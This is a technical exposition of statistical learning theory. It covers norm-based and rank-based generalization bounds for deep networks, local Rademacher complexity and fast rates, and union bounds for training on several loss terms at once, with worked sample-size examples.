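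Golowich and colleagues had an earlier way to remove the bound's dependence on the depth D. If the product of the spectral norms is not too far below the product of the Frobenius norms, at least one of the first few layers must be close to rank 1. Such a layer passes on little more than a single number, so the deep network is approximately a shallow one followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable, which adds little complexity. The resulting bound shrinks like 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many examples.

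Neither result removes √D from the bound for the class that has only Frobenius limits, because that class includes networks whose layers are all close to rank 1. A gap also remains for the class that limits the sum of absolute weights entering each unit. Maiale and colleagues give an upper bound for it that contains √(D + log d) and a lower bound that depends on neither D nor d. With ten layers and 1,000 pixels of value ±1, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 16.

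Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, approach the question through the functions that a network can represent. For a deep network, the path norm is a sum over all paths from the first layer to the output, with each path contributing the product of the absolute weights along it. Many different networks compute the same function, so they define a norm on functions that never exceeds the path norm of any ReLU network computing them. The class of functions with norm at most 1 has complexity at most

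2C · √( (D·log 2 + log(d + 1)) / n )

for ReLU, where C depends on the limits on the inputs and on the first layer. This is the Golowich rate again. The paper also covers activations without the rescaling property, at the price of further logarithmic terms and, for those with slopes above 1, a factor that grows with depth. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a maximum slope of about 1.13.

Nakhleh and Nowak prove that √D is not needed for functions of a single variable. A deep ReLU class with norm at most 1 lies inside a fixed multiple of the class with one hidden layer, and the multiple doesn't depend on depth. It follows that in higher dimensions, functions in the deep classes can't oscillate quickly along any straight line. A limit on this norm rules out well-known examples of small deep networks that oscillate very fast, because they rely on weights that multiply the slope at each layer.

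Much less is known about functions of several variables. The logarithm of the covering number N(ε) of the deep ReLU classes is at most of order (D + log d)/ε² and at least of order (1/ε)^(2d/(d+3)). The exponent of 1/ε is 2 in the upper bound, while in the lower bound it is 1.94 for d = 100 input coordinates and 0.8 for d = 2. The lower bound comes from the class with one hidden layer, because little is known about which functions the deeper classes add. One known example is a pyramid, which a network can represent at finite norm with two hidden layers but not with one.

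### Spectral norms and covering numbers

Frobenius norms can greatly overstate how much a network can stretch its input. If each of ten layers has Frobenius norm 2 and spectral norm 1, the output cannot be longer than the input, but the Golowich bound is proportional to the product of the Frobenius norms, which is 2^10 = 1,024. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the Frobenius norm can exceed the spectral norm by an arbitrarily large factor when the width is unrestricted.

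Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound in which only spectral norms are multiplied together. Let s_j be the spectral norm of W_j, and let t_j be the sum of the lengths of its rows, that is, of the weight vectors of its units. For a ReLU network, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the complexity term for the margin loss is

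X/(γ√n) · s₁·…·s_D · [ (t₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (t_D/s_D)^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

The first step of the proof covers the possible outputs of one layer on the sample. A matrix whose row lengths sum to at most t is a weighted average of simple matrices. The average of k of these, drawn at random with the weights as probabilities, reproduces the layer's outputs with an error of about tX√n/√k, where X bounds the length of the layer's input vectors. For an error of ε, k = t²X²n/ε² draws are enough, and a layer of width m has at most (2m²)^k possible averages. This technique is called Maurey's lemma.

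The second step goes through the layers in order. ReLU never increases distances, so an error made in layer j grows by a factor of at most s_{j+1}·…·s_D on its way to the output. The covering numbers of the layers multiply, so their logarithms add. Dividing the total error optimally among the layers gives the exponents 2/3 and 3/2. Dudley's integral then turns the covering number into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. The number of categories doesn't appear explicitly because the proof covers the whole output vector at once rather than each output separately.

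The theorem also holds with W_j in t_j replaced by its difference from a reference matrix chosen in advance, which is useful if training changes the weights only a little.

This bound has no factor like 2^D, but it still depends on depth. Each ratio t_j/s_j is at least 1, so the bracket is at least D^(3/2). Golowich and colleagues note that the bound is therefore trivial once D reaches about n^(1/3), even if the product of the spectral norms is 1. With 10,000 examples, this happens at about 22 layers.

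Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky prove a lower bound of a constant times s₁·…·s_D·X/√n on the complexity if all inputs have length X. (The published statement lacks a factor of 1/n.) This matches the product in the upper bound but not the bracketed factor. However, some dependence on size is unavoidable if only the spectral norms are bounded. Golowich and colleagues construct networks of width m and a dataset for which the complexity is larger by a further factor of √m. Beyond depth 1, their construction needs an activation that acts on several units jointly, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

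### Counting weights, and counting fewer of them

The oldest bounds do not depend on the size of the weights. According to Neyshabur and colleagues, a network with hard-threshold units has a VC dimension equal to its number of weights P, up to logarithmic factors. With continuous activations, the VC dimension can be larger. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) gives the order of the tightest such bounds as √(PD/n), where D is the depth and n is the number of examples. A network with ten layers of width 100 has about 100,000 weights, so this bound falls below 1 only with more than a million examples.

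That can still be a great improvement on a product of norms. Ledent and colleagues consider a network with D layers whose weight matrices each have r singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Every spectral norm is 1, so the network never lengthens a vector, but every Frobenius norm is √r, so the product of the Frobenius norms is r^(D/2). The number of examples needed grows with the square of the complexity bound, so it is proportional to r^D. With ten layers, r^D is about 9.8 million for r = 5 and 10^20 for r = 100.

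A matrix of rank r and width m has only about 2mr free parameters instead of m². Ledent and colleagues prove that one can count these instead, so the number of examples is of order m·r·D² instead of m²·D². For matrices that are only approximately of low rank, they use the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values, written ‖W_j‖_p^p, with p between 0 and 2. At p = 0 this is the rank, and at p = 2 it is the squared Frobenius norm. If every layer has width m, the main term of the bound is of order

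√(D/n) · [ Σ over j of (X·s₁·…·s_D)^(2p/(p+2)) · ( ‖W_j‖_p^p / s_j^p )^(2/(p+2)) · (2m)^(1+p/(p+2)) ]^(1/2)

apart from logarithms, constants of the loss and a small power of D. At p = 0 the product of spectral norms has the exponent 0 and disappears. A larger p makes the bound less sensitive to the many tiny singular values of a realistic matrix, but brings the product back.

The proof splits each matrix into two parts by comparing its singular values with a threshold τ. Only a few singular values can exceed τ, so the part above τ has low rank, and the proof bounds its complexity by counting parameters. The part below τ has a small Frobenius norm, so the proof uses a norm-based covering bound for it. The best τ balances the two bounds.

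A theorem recalled by Ledent and colleagues gives some reason to expect low rank in practice. It concerns networks without activations, in which a matrix A is a product of D factors. If the factors are sufficiently wide, their smallest possible sum of squared weights is D times the sum of A's singular values, each raised to the power 2/D. As D grows, the sum of these powers approaches the rank of A. Weight decay in a deep linear network therefore favours low rank, and similar results exist for networks with activations under stronger conditions.

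The table compares the four kinds of bound for ten layers of width 100. We assume that all non-zero singular values are 1, that the rows within each matrix have the same length, and that X and γ are 1. The entries are rough numbers of examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Order | Rank 1 | Rank 5 | Rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms (Golowich and colleagues) | D·r^D | 10 | 100 million | 10^21 |
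| Spectral norms (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky) | D³·m·r | 100,000 | 500,000 | 10 million |
| Number of weights | D²·m² | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Rank (Ledent and colleagues) | D²·m·r | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |

No row gives the smallest bound in every case. The Frobenius bound is by far the smallest at rank 1 but too large to be useful at rank 100. If a class satisfies several kinds of limit, the resulting bounds all apply to the same number, R(F), so we can use the smallest without a union bound.

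The product of spectral norms is often a large overestimate because it corresponds to the worst case, in which every layer stretches its input as much as it can. A second theorem by Ledent and colleagues replaces the factors for the layers before layer j with the largest norm of any vector that enters layer j on the training sample.

Ledent and colleagues extend their results to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Their parameter count includes each shared weight only once. Earlier work adapted peeling to these networks and exploited the small number of inputs to each unit, but its bound still grows exponentially with depth unless each filter covers a single position. Ledent and colleagues also cite norm-based and parameter-counting bounds for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

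## How the bound shrinks as the sample grows

Most of the complexity bounds for network classes have the form A/√n, where A depends on the weights, the depth and the inputs but not on n. The confidence term also shrinks like 1/√n. If R(H) ≤ A/√n, the bound on the excess risk is therefore

L(f^) − L(g) ≤ [ 2A + b·√(2·log(2/delta)) ] / √n

Halving this bound takes four times as many examples, and dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many.

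### From a target error to a sample size

To guarantee an excess risk of at most ε, set the right-hand side equal to ε and solve for n:

n = [ 2A + b·√(2·log(2/delta)) ]² / ε²

The complexity term alone would require 4A²/ε² examples, and the confidence term alone would require 2b²·log(2/delta)/ε². In the running example, with A = 10, delta = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, these are 40,000 and 738. The total of 51,600 is larger than their sum because squaring adds a cross term, but it is never more than twice the sum.

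Increasing certainty by lowering delta from 0.05 to one in a million raises the total only to about 64,400, whereas doubling A raises it to 182,500.

If the complexity bound contains log n, the equation for the required sample size has n on both sides, and we have to solve it by repeated substitution. For classifiers with VC dimension 100, the complexity term falls to 0.1 when n = 20,000·log(en/100). Starting from n = 20,000, successive substitutions give 126,000, 163,000 and 168,000, and converge to about 168,600.

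### Why 1/√n can be pessimistic

The complexity of a whole class can hardly ever shrink faster than 1/√n. Suppose H contains two functions whose root-mean-square difference on the sample is q. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half of their absolute difference, so by Khintchine's inequality

R^(H) ≥ ½ · E| (1/n)·Σσᵢ[ℓ₁(zᵢ) − ℓ₂(zᵢ)] | ≥ 0.35·q/√n

If F contains only a perfect classifier and one that errs on half of all inputs, then q is about 0.7 and the complexity is at least about 0.25/√n. But ERM can choose the bad classifier only if that classifier makes no errors on the sample, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) identifies this as the shortcoming of "global" complexity, because ERM is likely to pick a function with a small error, so only a small part of the class matters.

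Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, shows with a little algebra how much there is to gain. Since L^(f^) ≤ L^(g),

L(f^) − L(g) ≤ [L(f^) − L(g)] − [L^(f^) − L^(g)]

The excess risk is thus at most the amount by which the sample underestimates it. Pretend for a moment that f^ is a fixed function. The sample estimate is then an average of n independent differences ℓ_f − ℓ_g, and its typical error is s/√n, where s is their standard deviation. If s is a constant, this gives the usual 1/√n. But when f^ is close to g, the two have nearly the same loss on most examples, and s is small. Write e for the excess risk and suppose that s² ≤ C·e. Then e is at most about √(C·e/n), and dividing both sides by √e and squaring gives

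e ≤ C/n

Halving this bound takes only twice as many examples.

### Local complexity and its fixed point

The real f^ depends on the sample, so we again need a uniform bound, but only over functions near g. Let the loss be G-Lipschitz, and let F(r) be the set of functions f in F with G²·E[(f(x) − g(x))²] ≤ r. The local Rademacher complexity is R(F(r)).

The condition s² ≤ C·e now becomes a requirement on the whole class. The Bernstein condition is that, for every f in F,

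G² · E[(f(x) − g(x))²] ≤ C · [L(f) − L(g)]

The left-hand side is at least the mean square of ℓ_f − ℓ_g, because the loss is G-Lipschitz. Under the condition, any function with nearly the smallest risk makes nearly the same predictions as g.

A rough bound on the excess risk of f^ now places f^ in some F(r). The complexity of F(r) is smaller than that of F, so it gives a better bound, which places f^ in a smaller F(r), and so on. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson use sub-root functions to find where this process stops. A function ψ(r) is sub-root if it is non-negative and never decreases, and ψ(r)/√r never increases. Unless it is zero everywhere, such a function has exactly one positive fixed point r*, where ψ(r*) = r*. If r is above r*, each replacement of r with ψ(r) reduces the ratio r/r* to its square root or less, so seven steps are enough to get from 10,000 times r* to within 10% of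 it.

If F is convex, the local complexity is itself sub-root. For r′ < r, scaling f − g by √(r′/r) moves f from F(r) into F(r′), so R(F(r′)) is at least √(r′/r) times R(F(r)).

The theorem takes any sub-root function ψ with ψ(r) ≥ C·G·R(F(r)) for all r ≥ r*. Under the Bernstein condition, with probability at least 1 − delta,

L(f^) − L(g) ≤ 705·r*/C + (22b + 27C) · log(1/delta)/n

The confidence term now shrinks like 1/n, and the complexity term shrinks as fast as r*. (The published corollary omits G² from the Bernstein condition, but its constants then follow from the proof only if G is at most 1.) The proof divides each excess loss by a weight that grows with its variance, so that Talagrand's concentration inequality covers them all at once. Unlike McDiarmid's inequality, Talagrand's takes the variance into account.

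### Least squares in d dimensions

Let F be a convex set of linear functions w·x on d coordinates, with the squared loss and prediction errors of at most 1. The loss then lies in [0, 1] and its slope is at most 2, so G = 2.

To check the Bernstein condition, recall that h is the best predictor of any kind. For the squared loss, L(f) equals L(h) plus E[(f − h)²], so g is the point of F nearest to h. The directions from g to h and from g to any other f in a convex set form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and therefore

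L(f) − L(g) ≥ E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

This is the Bernstein condition with C = 4.

For the local complexity, change coordinates so that the inputs have uncorrelated coordinates, each with a mean square of 1. Functions in F(r) differ from g by u·x with |u|² ≤ r/4, and the mean squared length of x is d. The calculation for linear functions gives R(F(r)) ≤ ½·√(dr/n), so we can take

ψ(r) = 4·√(dr/n), and hence r* = 16d/n

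For delta = 0.05, the excess risk is at most 2,820·d/n + 390/n, a rate of d/n. The complexity term does not depend on any limit on the length of w.

However, the constant is large. For d = 10 the bound is about 28,600/n, while the global bound for the same class is about 9/√n, which is smaller until n reaches ten million. If the linear model is correct, the excess risk of ordinary least squares is typically at most about 2.5/n here. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson say they have no reason to think their constants are optimal.

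Many classes lie between d dimensions and infinitely many. For kernel methods with functions of norm at most 1, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson bound the fixed point, up to constants, by

the smallest value over k of k/n + √( (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/n )

where λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of the matrix of kernel values divided by n. The first k directions count as parameters, and the rest contribute only through their total size. Taking k = 0 recovers 1/√n. If the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then for 10,000 examples k = 10 gives 0.0013 instead of 0.01.

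### Why the Bernstein condition can fail for networks

The least-squares example depended on the convexity of the class. According to *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (2016), for a strongly convex loss it is enough that the midpoint between f and g is never better than g. This holds in a convex class, because the midpoint belongs to F and g is the best function in F, but it can fail in other classes.

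Suppose F contains only the constants −½ and +½, and the answers are −1 or +1 with a mean of μ, slightly above zero. With the squared loss, +½ has the lower risk, but only by 2μ. The mean squared distance between the two functions is 1, so C must be at least of order 1/μ. ERM picks the constant with the same sign as the sample mean. If μ = 1/√n, it picks the wrong one with probability about 16%, and its excess risk is then 2/√n. A better proof therefore could not remove the slow rate. *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* (2014) cites a more general result by Mendelson that C grows without limit as the distribution approaches one for which two different functions are equally good.

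Network classes of fixed width are usually not convex, because the average of two networks with m hidden units may need 2m units. The class of one-hidden-layer networks with bounded path norm and unlimited width is convex, so the least-squares argument applies to it.

The condition can also hold without convexity. If F contains h, then g = h, and L(f) − L(h) = E[(f − h)²] for the squared loss. *Generalization bound of globally optimal non-convex neural network training* (2020) verifies the condition for the squared and logistic losses when the network outputs and the target function are bounded. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) studies fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix to a model's weights. It assumes that, near the best adjustment, the excess risk is at least λ times the squared distance from that adjustment. This gives a Bernstein condition with C proportional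 to 1/λ, so the guarantee weakens as the risk becomes flatter.

Another remedy is to return a function outside the class. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2022), in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*, explain that for m bounded functions and the squared loss, methods that always return one of the m functions can't guarantee a rate better than order 1/√n. Audibert's star algorithm achieves the best possible rate, log(m)/n, by running ERM twice. It first finds f^, then searches the line segments from f^ to every other function in the class. In the example with two constants, the segment contains values near zero, which are better than either constant. Vijaykumar (2021), in *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation*, extends the method to other losses, including the logistic loss. For networks, a point on such a segment is a weighted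 average of two networks, so it takes twice as much memory and computation as a single network.

Weaker versions of the condition give rates between 1/√n and 1/n. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) uses a version in which the variance is at most C·e^β, with β between 0 and 1. The same algebra then gives e ≤ (C/n)^(1/(2−β)). The rate is 1/n for β = 1 and n^(−2/3) for β = ½, and it approaches 1/√n as β approaches 0. In classification, β is larger when fewer inputs have nearly equal chances of belonging to either class.

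### Faster rates when the best loss is small

Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, obtain fast rates without assuming that the class or the loss is convex. They require the loss to be non-negative and S-smooth, meaning that its slope is S-Lipschitz as a function of the prediction. Such a loss φ satisfies

|φ′(t)| ≤ √(4S·φ(t))

If the slope were steep where the loss is small, the loss would fall below zero a short distance away. So the Lipschitz constant that enters the contraction rule is itself small near a good fit. Srebro and colleagues show that, among functions with training loss at most r, the loss class has complexity of at most about √(Sr)·R, where R is the complexity of F on the worst possible sample. The fixed point of √(Sr)·R is r* = S·R². With R = A/√n, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their theorem is

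L(f^) − L(g) ≤ A·√(S·L(g)/n) + S·A²/n + √(b·L(g)·log(1/delta)/n) + b·log(1/delta)/n

If L(g) = 0, only the terms of order 1/n remain. The sample size needed for an excess risk of ε is of order

[ S·A² + b·log(1/delta) ]/ε · [L(g) + ε]/ε

The number of examples needed grows like 1/ε as long as ε is not much smaller than L(g). It grows like 1/ε² only when we want to know the best achievable risk to within a small fraction of its value. For ε = 0.01, a class with L(g) = 0.01 needs twice as many examples as one with L(g) = 0, and a class with L(g) = 0.3 needs 31 times as many.

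As with the fixed-point theorem, the constants are too large for direct use. Srebro and colleagues show only that the leading constant is below 100,000, and the term S·A²/n is also multiplied by log³n. If the constant were 100,000, a class with A = 10, S = 1 and L(g) = 0 would need about 170 billion examples before the bound fell below 1.

Smoothness is necessary for this result. In an example adapted from Srebro and colleagues, there are 2n equally likely inputs, each with a single non-zero coordinate that no other input shares, and the answers are ±1/√(2n) with unknown signs. Some linear function with a weight vector of length 1 fits all of them perfectly. But n examples reveal at most half of the signs, and on the remaining inputs no guess has an expected absolute error below 1/√(2n). With the absolute loss, the risk is therefore at least 0.35/√n even though L(g) = 0. With the squared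 loss, which is smooth, the same argument gives a lower bound of only 0.25/n.

When L(g) is above zero, the term of order √(L(g)/n) is unavoidable if the only constraint is on the length of the weights, even for the squared loss. This is consistent with the d/n rate for least squares because Srebro and colleagues let the dimension grow with the sample, as d = √n/σ for noise of variance σ². The usual error σ²d/n then equals σ/√n, which is √(L(g)/n).

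### Classes that grow with the sample

The best network size grows with the sample size n. How fast it grows depends on whether the estimation error of a network with N weights is of order N/n or √(N/n).

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning For Elliptic PDEs*, work this out for networks that solve the static Schrödinger equation from n randomly sampled points. They analyse the Deep Ritz method, which trains the network to minimise an energy that is lowest at the true solution. If the solution has s derivatives and depends on d coordinates, a network with N weights can approximate it with an error of order N^(−2(s−1)/d). The exponent contains s−1 rather than s because the energy also depends on the solution's slope. The energy rises at least quadratically with distance from the true solution, so localisation works even though the network class is not convex.

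Set the approximation error equal to the localised estimation error and solve for N:

N^(−2(s−1)/d) = N/n gives N = n^(d/(d+2s−2)) and an error of n^(−(2s−2)/(d+2s−2))

With √(N/n) on the right instead, the error is n^(−(2s−2)/(d+4s−4)), the rate in earlier work. Logarithmic factors are left out in both cases.

For d = 3 and s = 3, the exponent is 4/7 under the localised analysis and 4/11 under the global one. Halving the error therefore takes 3.4 times as many points under the localised analysis and 6.7 times as many under the global one. In ten dimensions these factors rise to 11 and 23. For d = 3 and s = 3, Lu and colleagues reach a higher exponent, 4/5, by modifying the energy and replacing the network with a Fourier series, and they prove that no method can do better.

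The networks in this theory are very small. With a million sample points and d = s = 3, N is about 370, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### A 1/n rate for gradient descent on deep networks

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves a fast rate for networks that gradient descent finds. The network has D hidden ReLU layers and learns to separate two classes under the logistic loss. The inputs have length 1, the initial weights are random, and the output weights stay fixed.

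The main assumption concerns the network before training. For each input, the derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights form a vector, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) features. The assumption is that some linear classifier on these features, with a weight vector of length 1, separates the training examples with a margin of at least γ. The proof treats this classifier as fixed before the sample is drawn, so in effect the same classifier must work for the whole distribution.

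If the number of steps times the step size is of order n, then with high probability the average risk over all steps is at most of order

D⁶ / (nγ²)

up to logarithms. The dependence on n and γ is the best possible, again up to logarithms. Earlier results for deep ReLU networks shrank only like 1/√n, and an earlier 1/n result for deep networks required smooth activations and grew exponentially with depth. Here doubling the depth multiplies the bound by 64. That is still a steep price: with D = 10 and γ = 0.1, D⁶/γ² is 100 million.

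The proof is an application of optimistic rates:

- Some network close to the random start has a very small loss, and gradient descent never moves far from it. A ball around that network can therefore serve as the class F.
- Inside the ball, the output is almost a linear function of the weights. The Rademacher complexity is then about √(Q/n), where Q is the squared radius of the ball, of order D²/γ².
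- The logistic loss is smooth and the training loss is close to zero, so the theorem by Srebro and colleagues turns this complexity into a risk of order Q/n. A bound on the largest loss inside the ball contributes the remaining factor of D⁴.

The result requires a network width of at least order n³·D¹⁶·d/γ⁸, which is more than 10²² units per layer for n = 1,000, D = 2, d = 10 and γ = 0.1. Li, Guo and colleagues also ran a small experiment with one hidden layer of 128 units, on data for which 1/γ is of order d. The test error was about 0.15·d²/n, in line with the predicted rate. This supports the dependence on n and γ at a far smaller width than the theorem requires, but it doesn't test the dependence on depth.

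At such widths the weights barely move, and the network behaves like a linear model in its initial NTK features. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) obtains fast rates outside this regime. Its hard-margin condition requires the more likely label of every input to have probability above one half by at least a fixed amount. The theorem is about the exact minimiser of a regularised squared loss, so it leaves open whether gradient descent can find it.

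## Union bounds over several loss terms measured on one sample

The theorems so far concern a single loss, but people often train a network to keep several losses low at once. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) survey such problems in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*. A vision system may have to outline objects and estimate their distance, a classifier may have to be accurate and fair, and developers want a language model to be helpful, harmless and honest.

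Suppose K loss terms, each with values between 0 and b, are measured on the same n examples. We write L_k(f) and L^_k(f) for the risk and empirical risk of f under term k, and H_k for the loss class of that term.

### Splitting delta among the terms

The one-sided uniform bound holds for each term separately, with any failure probability we like. Choose delta/K for each. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the K bounds fails is at most K · delta/K = delta. So with probability at least 1 − delta, every f in F and every k satisfy

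L_k(f) ≤ L^_k(f) + 2R(H_k) + b · √( log(K/delta) / (2n) )

The union bound leaves the complexity term for each loss term k unchanged. Only the confidence term grows with the number of loss terms, and it grows slowly. For b = 1, delta = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the confidence term is 0.012 for one loss term, 0.016 for ten and 0.022 for a thousand.

Since all the terms use the same examples, one unrepresentative sample can make many of the bounds fail together. As with finite classes, the union bound holds despite this dependence, which only affects how loose it is. If the K terms are identical, their bounds fail on exactly the same samples, so the probability that any of them fails is at most delta/K and the confidence term is wider than necessary.

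At the other extreme, suppose each example records K independent fair coin tosses, term k is the k-th toss, and F contains one function. With 1,000 terms and 10,000 examples, the largest gap exceeds about 0.019 on 5% of samples, and the bound gives 0.022. Nearly all of that difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The union bound is almost tight here, so no general theorem could omit the log K.

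If the terms closely resemble one another, applying McDiarmid's inequality once, to the largest deviation over all functions and all terms, works better than a union bound. Changing one example still moves this deviation by at most b/n, so the confidence term no longer depends on K. The complexity term becomes 2R(H), where H is the union of the K loss classes. For identical terms, the complexity does not increase. For unrelated terms, it can rise by an amount of order b·√(log K/n), which reintroduces the log K with a worse constant.

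The shares of delta can be unequal, as long as they add up to delta and we fix them before seeing the data. Suppose one of ten terms counts missed tumours and matters more than the rest. We could give it half of delta = 0.05 and divide the other half equally among the other nine. With 10,000 examples, its confidence term falls from 0.0163 under an equal split to 0.0136, and the others rise to 0.0172. Giving it all of delta would lower its confidence term only to 0.0122. The split makes little difference unless it is very lopsided, because delta enters through a logarithm.

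Some terms need no share at all. A weight-decay penalty depends on the network but not on the data, so its empirical value is its true value. Súkeník and Lampert include this case in a general lemma. Suppose that each term k has a two-sided uniform bound C_k(delta) of any kind, and let K count only the terms that depend on the data. Then with probability at least 1 − delta,

|L_k(f) − L^_k(f)| ≤ C_k(delta/K) for every f in F and every k

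with C_k = 0 for the data-independent terms. Súkeník and Lampert call this a straightforward consequence of the union bound, and say they spell it out because nobody had published it in this form.

The lemma also covers quantities that are not averages over examples, provided they have uniform bounds of their own. One such quantity could be a measure of unfairness, such as the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. Súkeník and Lampert know of no such bound for precision, the fraction of a search's results that are relevant. Precision fluctuates heavily when the search finds few of the relevant items.

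### The excess risk of a weighted sum

Training usually needs a single number to minimise. A rule that turns the K terms into one number is a scalarisation, and the most common one is a weighted sum. Let p₁, …, p_K be non-negative mixing weights that add up to 1 (they have nothing to do with the weights inside the network), and let

L_p(f) = p₁L₁(f) + … + p_K·L_K(f)

with L^_p(f) defined in the same way from the empirical risks. Let f^ minimise L^_p and let g minimise L_p. The decomposition of the excess risk works as before, and the bracket that compares the two training losses is again never positive. Therefore

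L_p(f^) − L_p(g) ≤ Σ p_k·[L_k(f^) − L^_k(f^)] + Σ p_k·[L^_k(g) − L_k(g)]

As with a single loss, the left-hand sum needs uniform bounds, now K of them, and the right-hand sum needs only Hoeffding's inequality, applied K times to g. That makes 2K events, so each gets a failure probability of delta/(2K). With probability at least 1 − delta,

L_p(f^) ≤ L_p(g) + 2·[p₁R(H₁) + … + p_K·R(H_K)] + b · √( 2·log(2K/delta) / n )

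The complexity term is a weighted average of the loss terms' complexities. Adding a hundred more loss terms leaves it unchanged if they are no more complex than the existing ones, and a complex loss term with a small mixing weight contributes little.

In the running example, each term has a loss in [0, 1] and R(H_k) ≤ 10/√n, and we want an excess risk of at most 0.1 at delta = 0.05. This requires 51,600 examples for one term, about 55,000 for ten, about 60,500 for a thousand, and about 67,200 for a million. The complexity term dominates the bound and doesn't depend on K.

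The weighted average of the confidence terms is smallest when each loss term's share of delta is roughly proportional to its mixing weight p_k. Suppose that one of ten loss terms has a mixing weight of 0.9 and the other nine split the remaining 0.1 equally. With 10,000 examples, the weighted average of the one-sided confidence terms is 0.0163 with equal shares and 0.0131 with proportional shares.

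### When the union bound is necessary

If we fix the mixing weights before seeing the data, we don't need the union bound over terms. The weighted loss on each example lies between 0 and b, so the single-loss theorem applies to it directly. The running example then requires 51,600 examples for any K.

The complexity term cannot be worse either. By the rule for sums, the complexity of the weighted loss class is at most the weighted average of the R(H_k), and it may be far smaller. For instance, if two loss terms sum to b on every example and each has weight 1/2, the weighted loss is the constant b/2, which has zero complexity.

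But this result applies only to the total. With a thousand equally weighted terms, a single term can have a gap of 1 and add only 0.001 to the total's gap. A separate guarantee for each term requires all K uniform bounds to hold at once, which is why the union bound is needed.

A guarantee for the largest of the K risks requires it too. We might hope to avoid it by taking the largest of the K losses on each example, which is again one bounded loss. However, its expectation is a different quantity. Suppose that two terms each have a loss of 1 on half of the inputs, and that the halves don't overlap. The largest risk is 0.5, but the expected largest loss is 1. For the largest risk itself, let f^ now minimise the largest L^_k and let g minimise the largest L_k. The same 2K events give

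max over k of L_k(f^) ≤ max over k of L_k(g) + 2 · max over k of R(H_k) + b · √( 2·log(2K/delta) / n )

The union bound also becomes necessary when the mixing weights depend on the data. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (Wegel, So and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who know beforehand which trade-off they want from people who choose after seeing the available trade-offs. The second group uses the sample to set the weights p.

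Training methods also often set the weights using the training sample. Chen and colleagues describe Dynamic Weight Average, which recomputes each term's weight from the ratio of its last two training losses. The single-loss theorem does not apply to the resulting weighted loss, because that loss was not fixed in advance.

The K uniform bounds do not depend on p, so on any sample where they hold, the K-term bound still holds for every p simultaneously. If we compare f^ with a function u fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies to u, and the bound above holds for all p with u in place of g. But the best function for p changes with p, so comparing f^ with it requires using the two-sided uniform bounds twice, which doubles the complexity term as before.

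The table gives the sample sizes for the running example.

| What should be at most 0.1 | Union over terms | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of a weighted sum, weights fixed in advance | no | 51,600 | 51,600 |
| Generalisation gap of every term | yes | 46,800 | 49,400 |
| Excess of the largest risk | yes | 55,000 | 60,500 |
| Weights chosen afterwards, compared with a fixed function | yes | 55,000 | 60,500 |
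| Weights chosen afterwards, compared with the best function for those weights | yes | 189,000 | 199,000 |

The jump in the last row comes from the doubled complexity term. It is partly an artefact of the proof, because the extra uniform bound only has to cover the functions that are best for some p, and these may form a much simpler class than F.

### Other ways of combining the terms

Súkeník and Lampert extend the argument from weighted sums to a broad family of scalarisations. Let U be a function of the K risks, and suppose that

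|U(a) − U(a′)| ≤ G · ‖a − a′‖

for all lists of risks a and a′. The norm ‖·‖ may be different for each U, but it must be monotonic, meaning that making a coordinate larger in size never makes the norm smaller. Write L(f) for the list of the K risks, L^(f) for the list of the K empirical risks, and C_k for C_k(delta/K). With probability at least 1 − delta, every such U and every f in F satisfy

|U(L(f)) − U(L^(f))| ≤ G · ‖(C₁, …, C_K)‖

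and the function that minimises U(L^(f)) has a value of U(L(f)) at most 2G·‖(C₁, …, C_K)‖ above the smallest in the class.

The Lipschitz condition bounds the difference between the two values of U by the norm of the K deviations. By the lemma, each deviation is at most C_k, so by monotonicity we can replace the deviations with these bounds. Applying the result twice, as before, gives the excess bound.

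For a weighted sum the right-hand side is p₁C₁ + … + p_K·C_K. For the largest risk it is the largest C_k. A more unusual example is the tilted risk,

(1/t) · log( [exp(t·L₁(f)) + … + exp(t·L_K(f))] / K )

which approaches the largest risk as t grows and the smallest as t goes to minus infinity. When the terms are the losses on different groups of people, a positive t favours fairness between the groups, and a negative t limits the influence of outlying groups. The slopes of this function with respect to the K risks are non-negative and add up to 1, so it changes by at most the largest change in any one risk. Its deviation is therefore at most the largest C_k, for all values of t at once, and a user can choose t after looking at the results.

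One could train a separate network for each of a million scalarisations without weakening the guarantee for any of them. Súkeník and Lampert contrast this with tuning on a validation set, where the guarantee gets worse with every candidate. A validation bound covers only a fixed set of functions and loosens with each one added. The uniform bound already covers every function in F, so extra scalarisations don't loosen it, but this coverage requires a large complexity term R(H_k) from the start.

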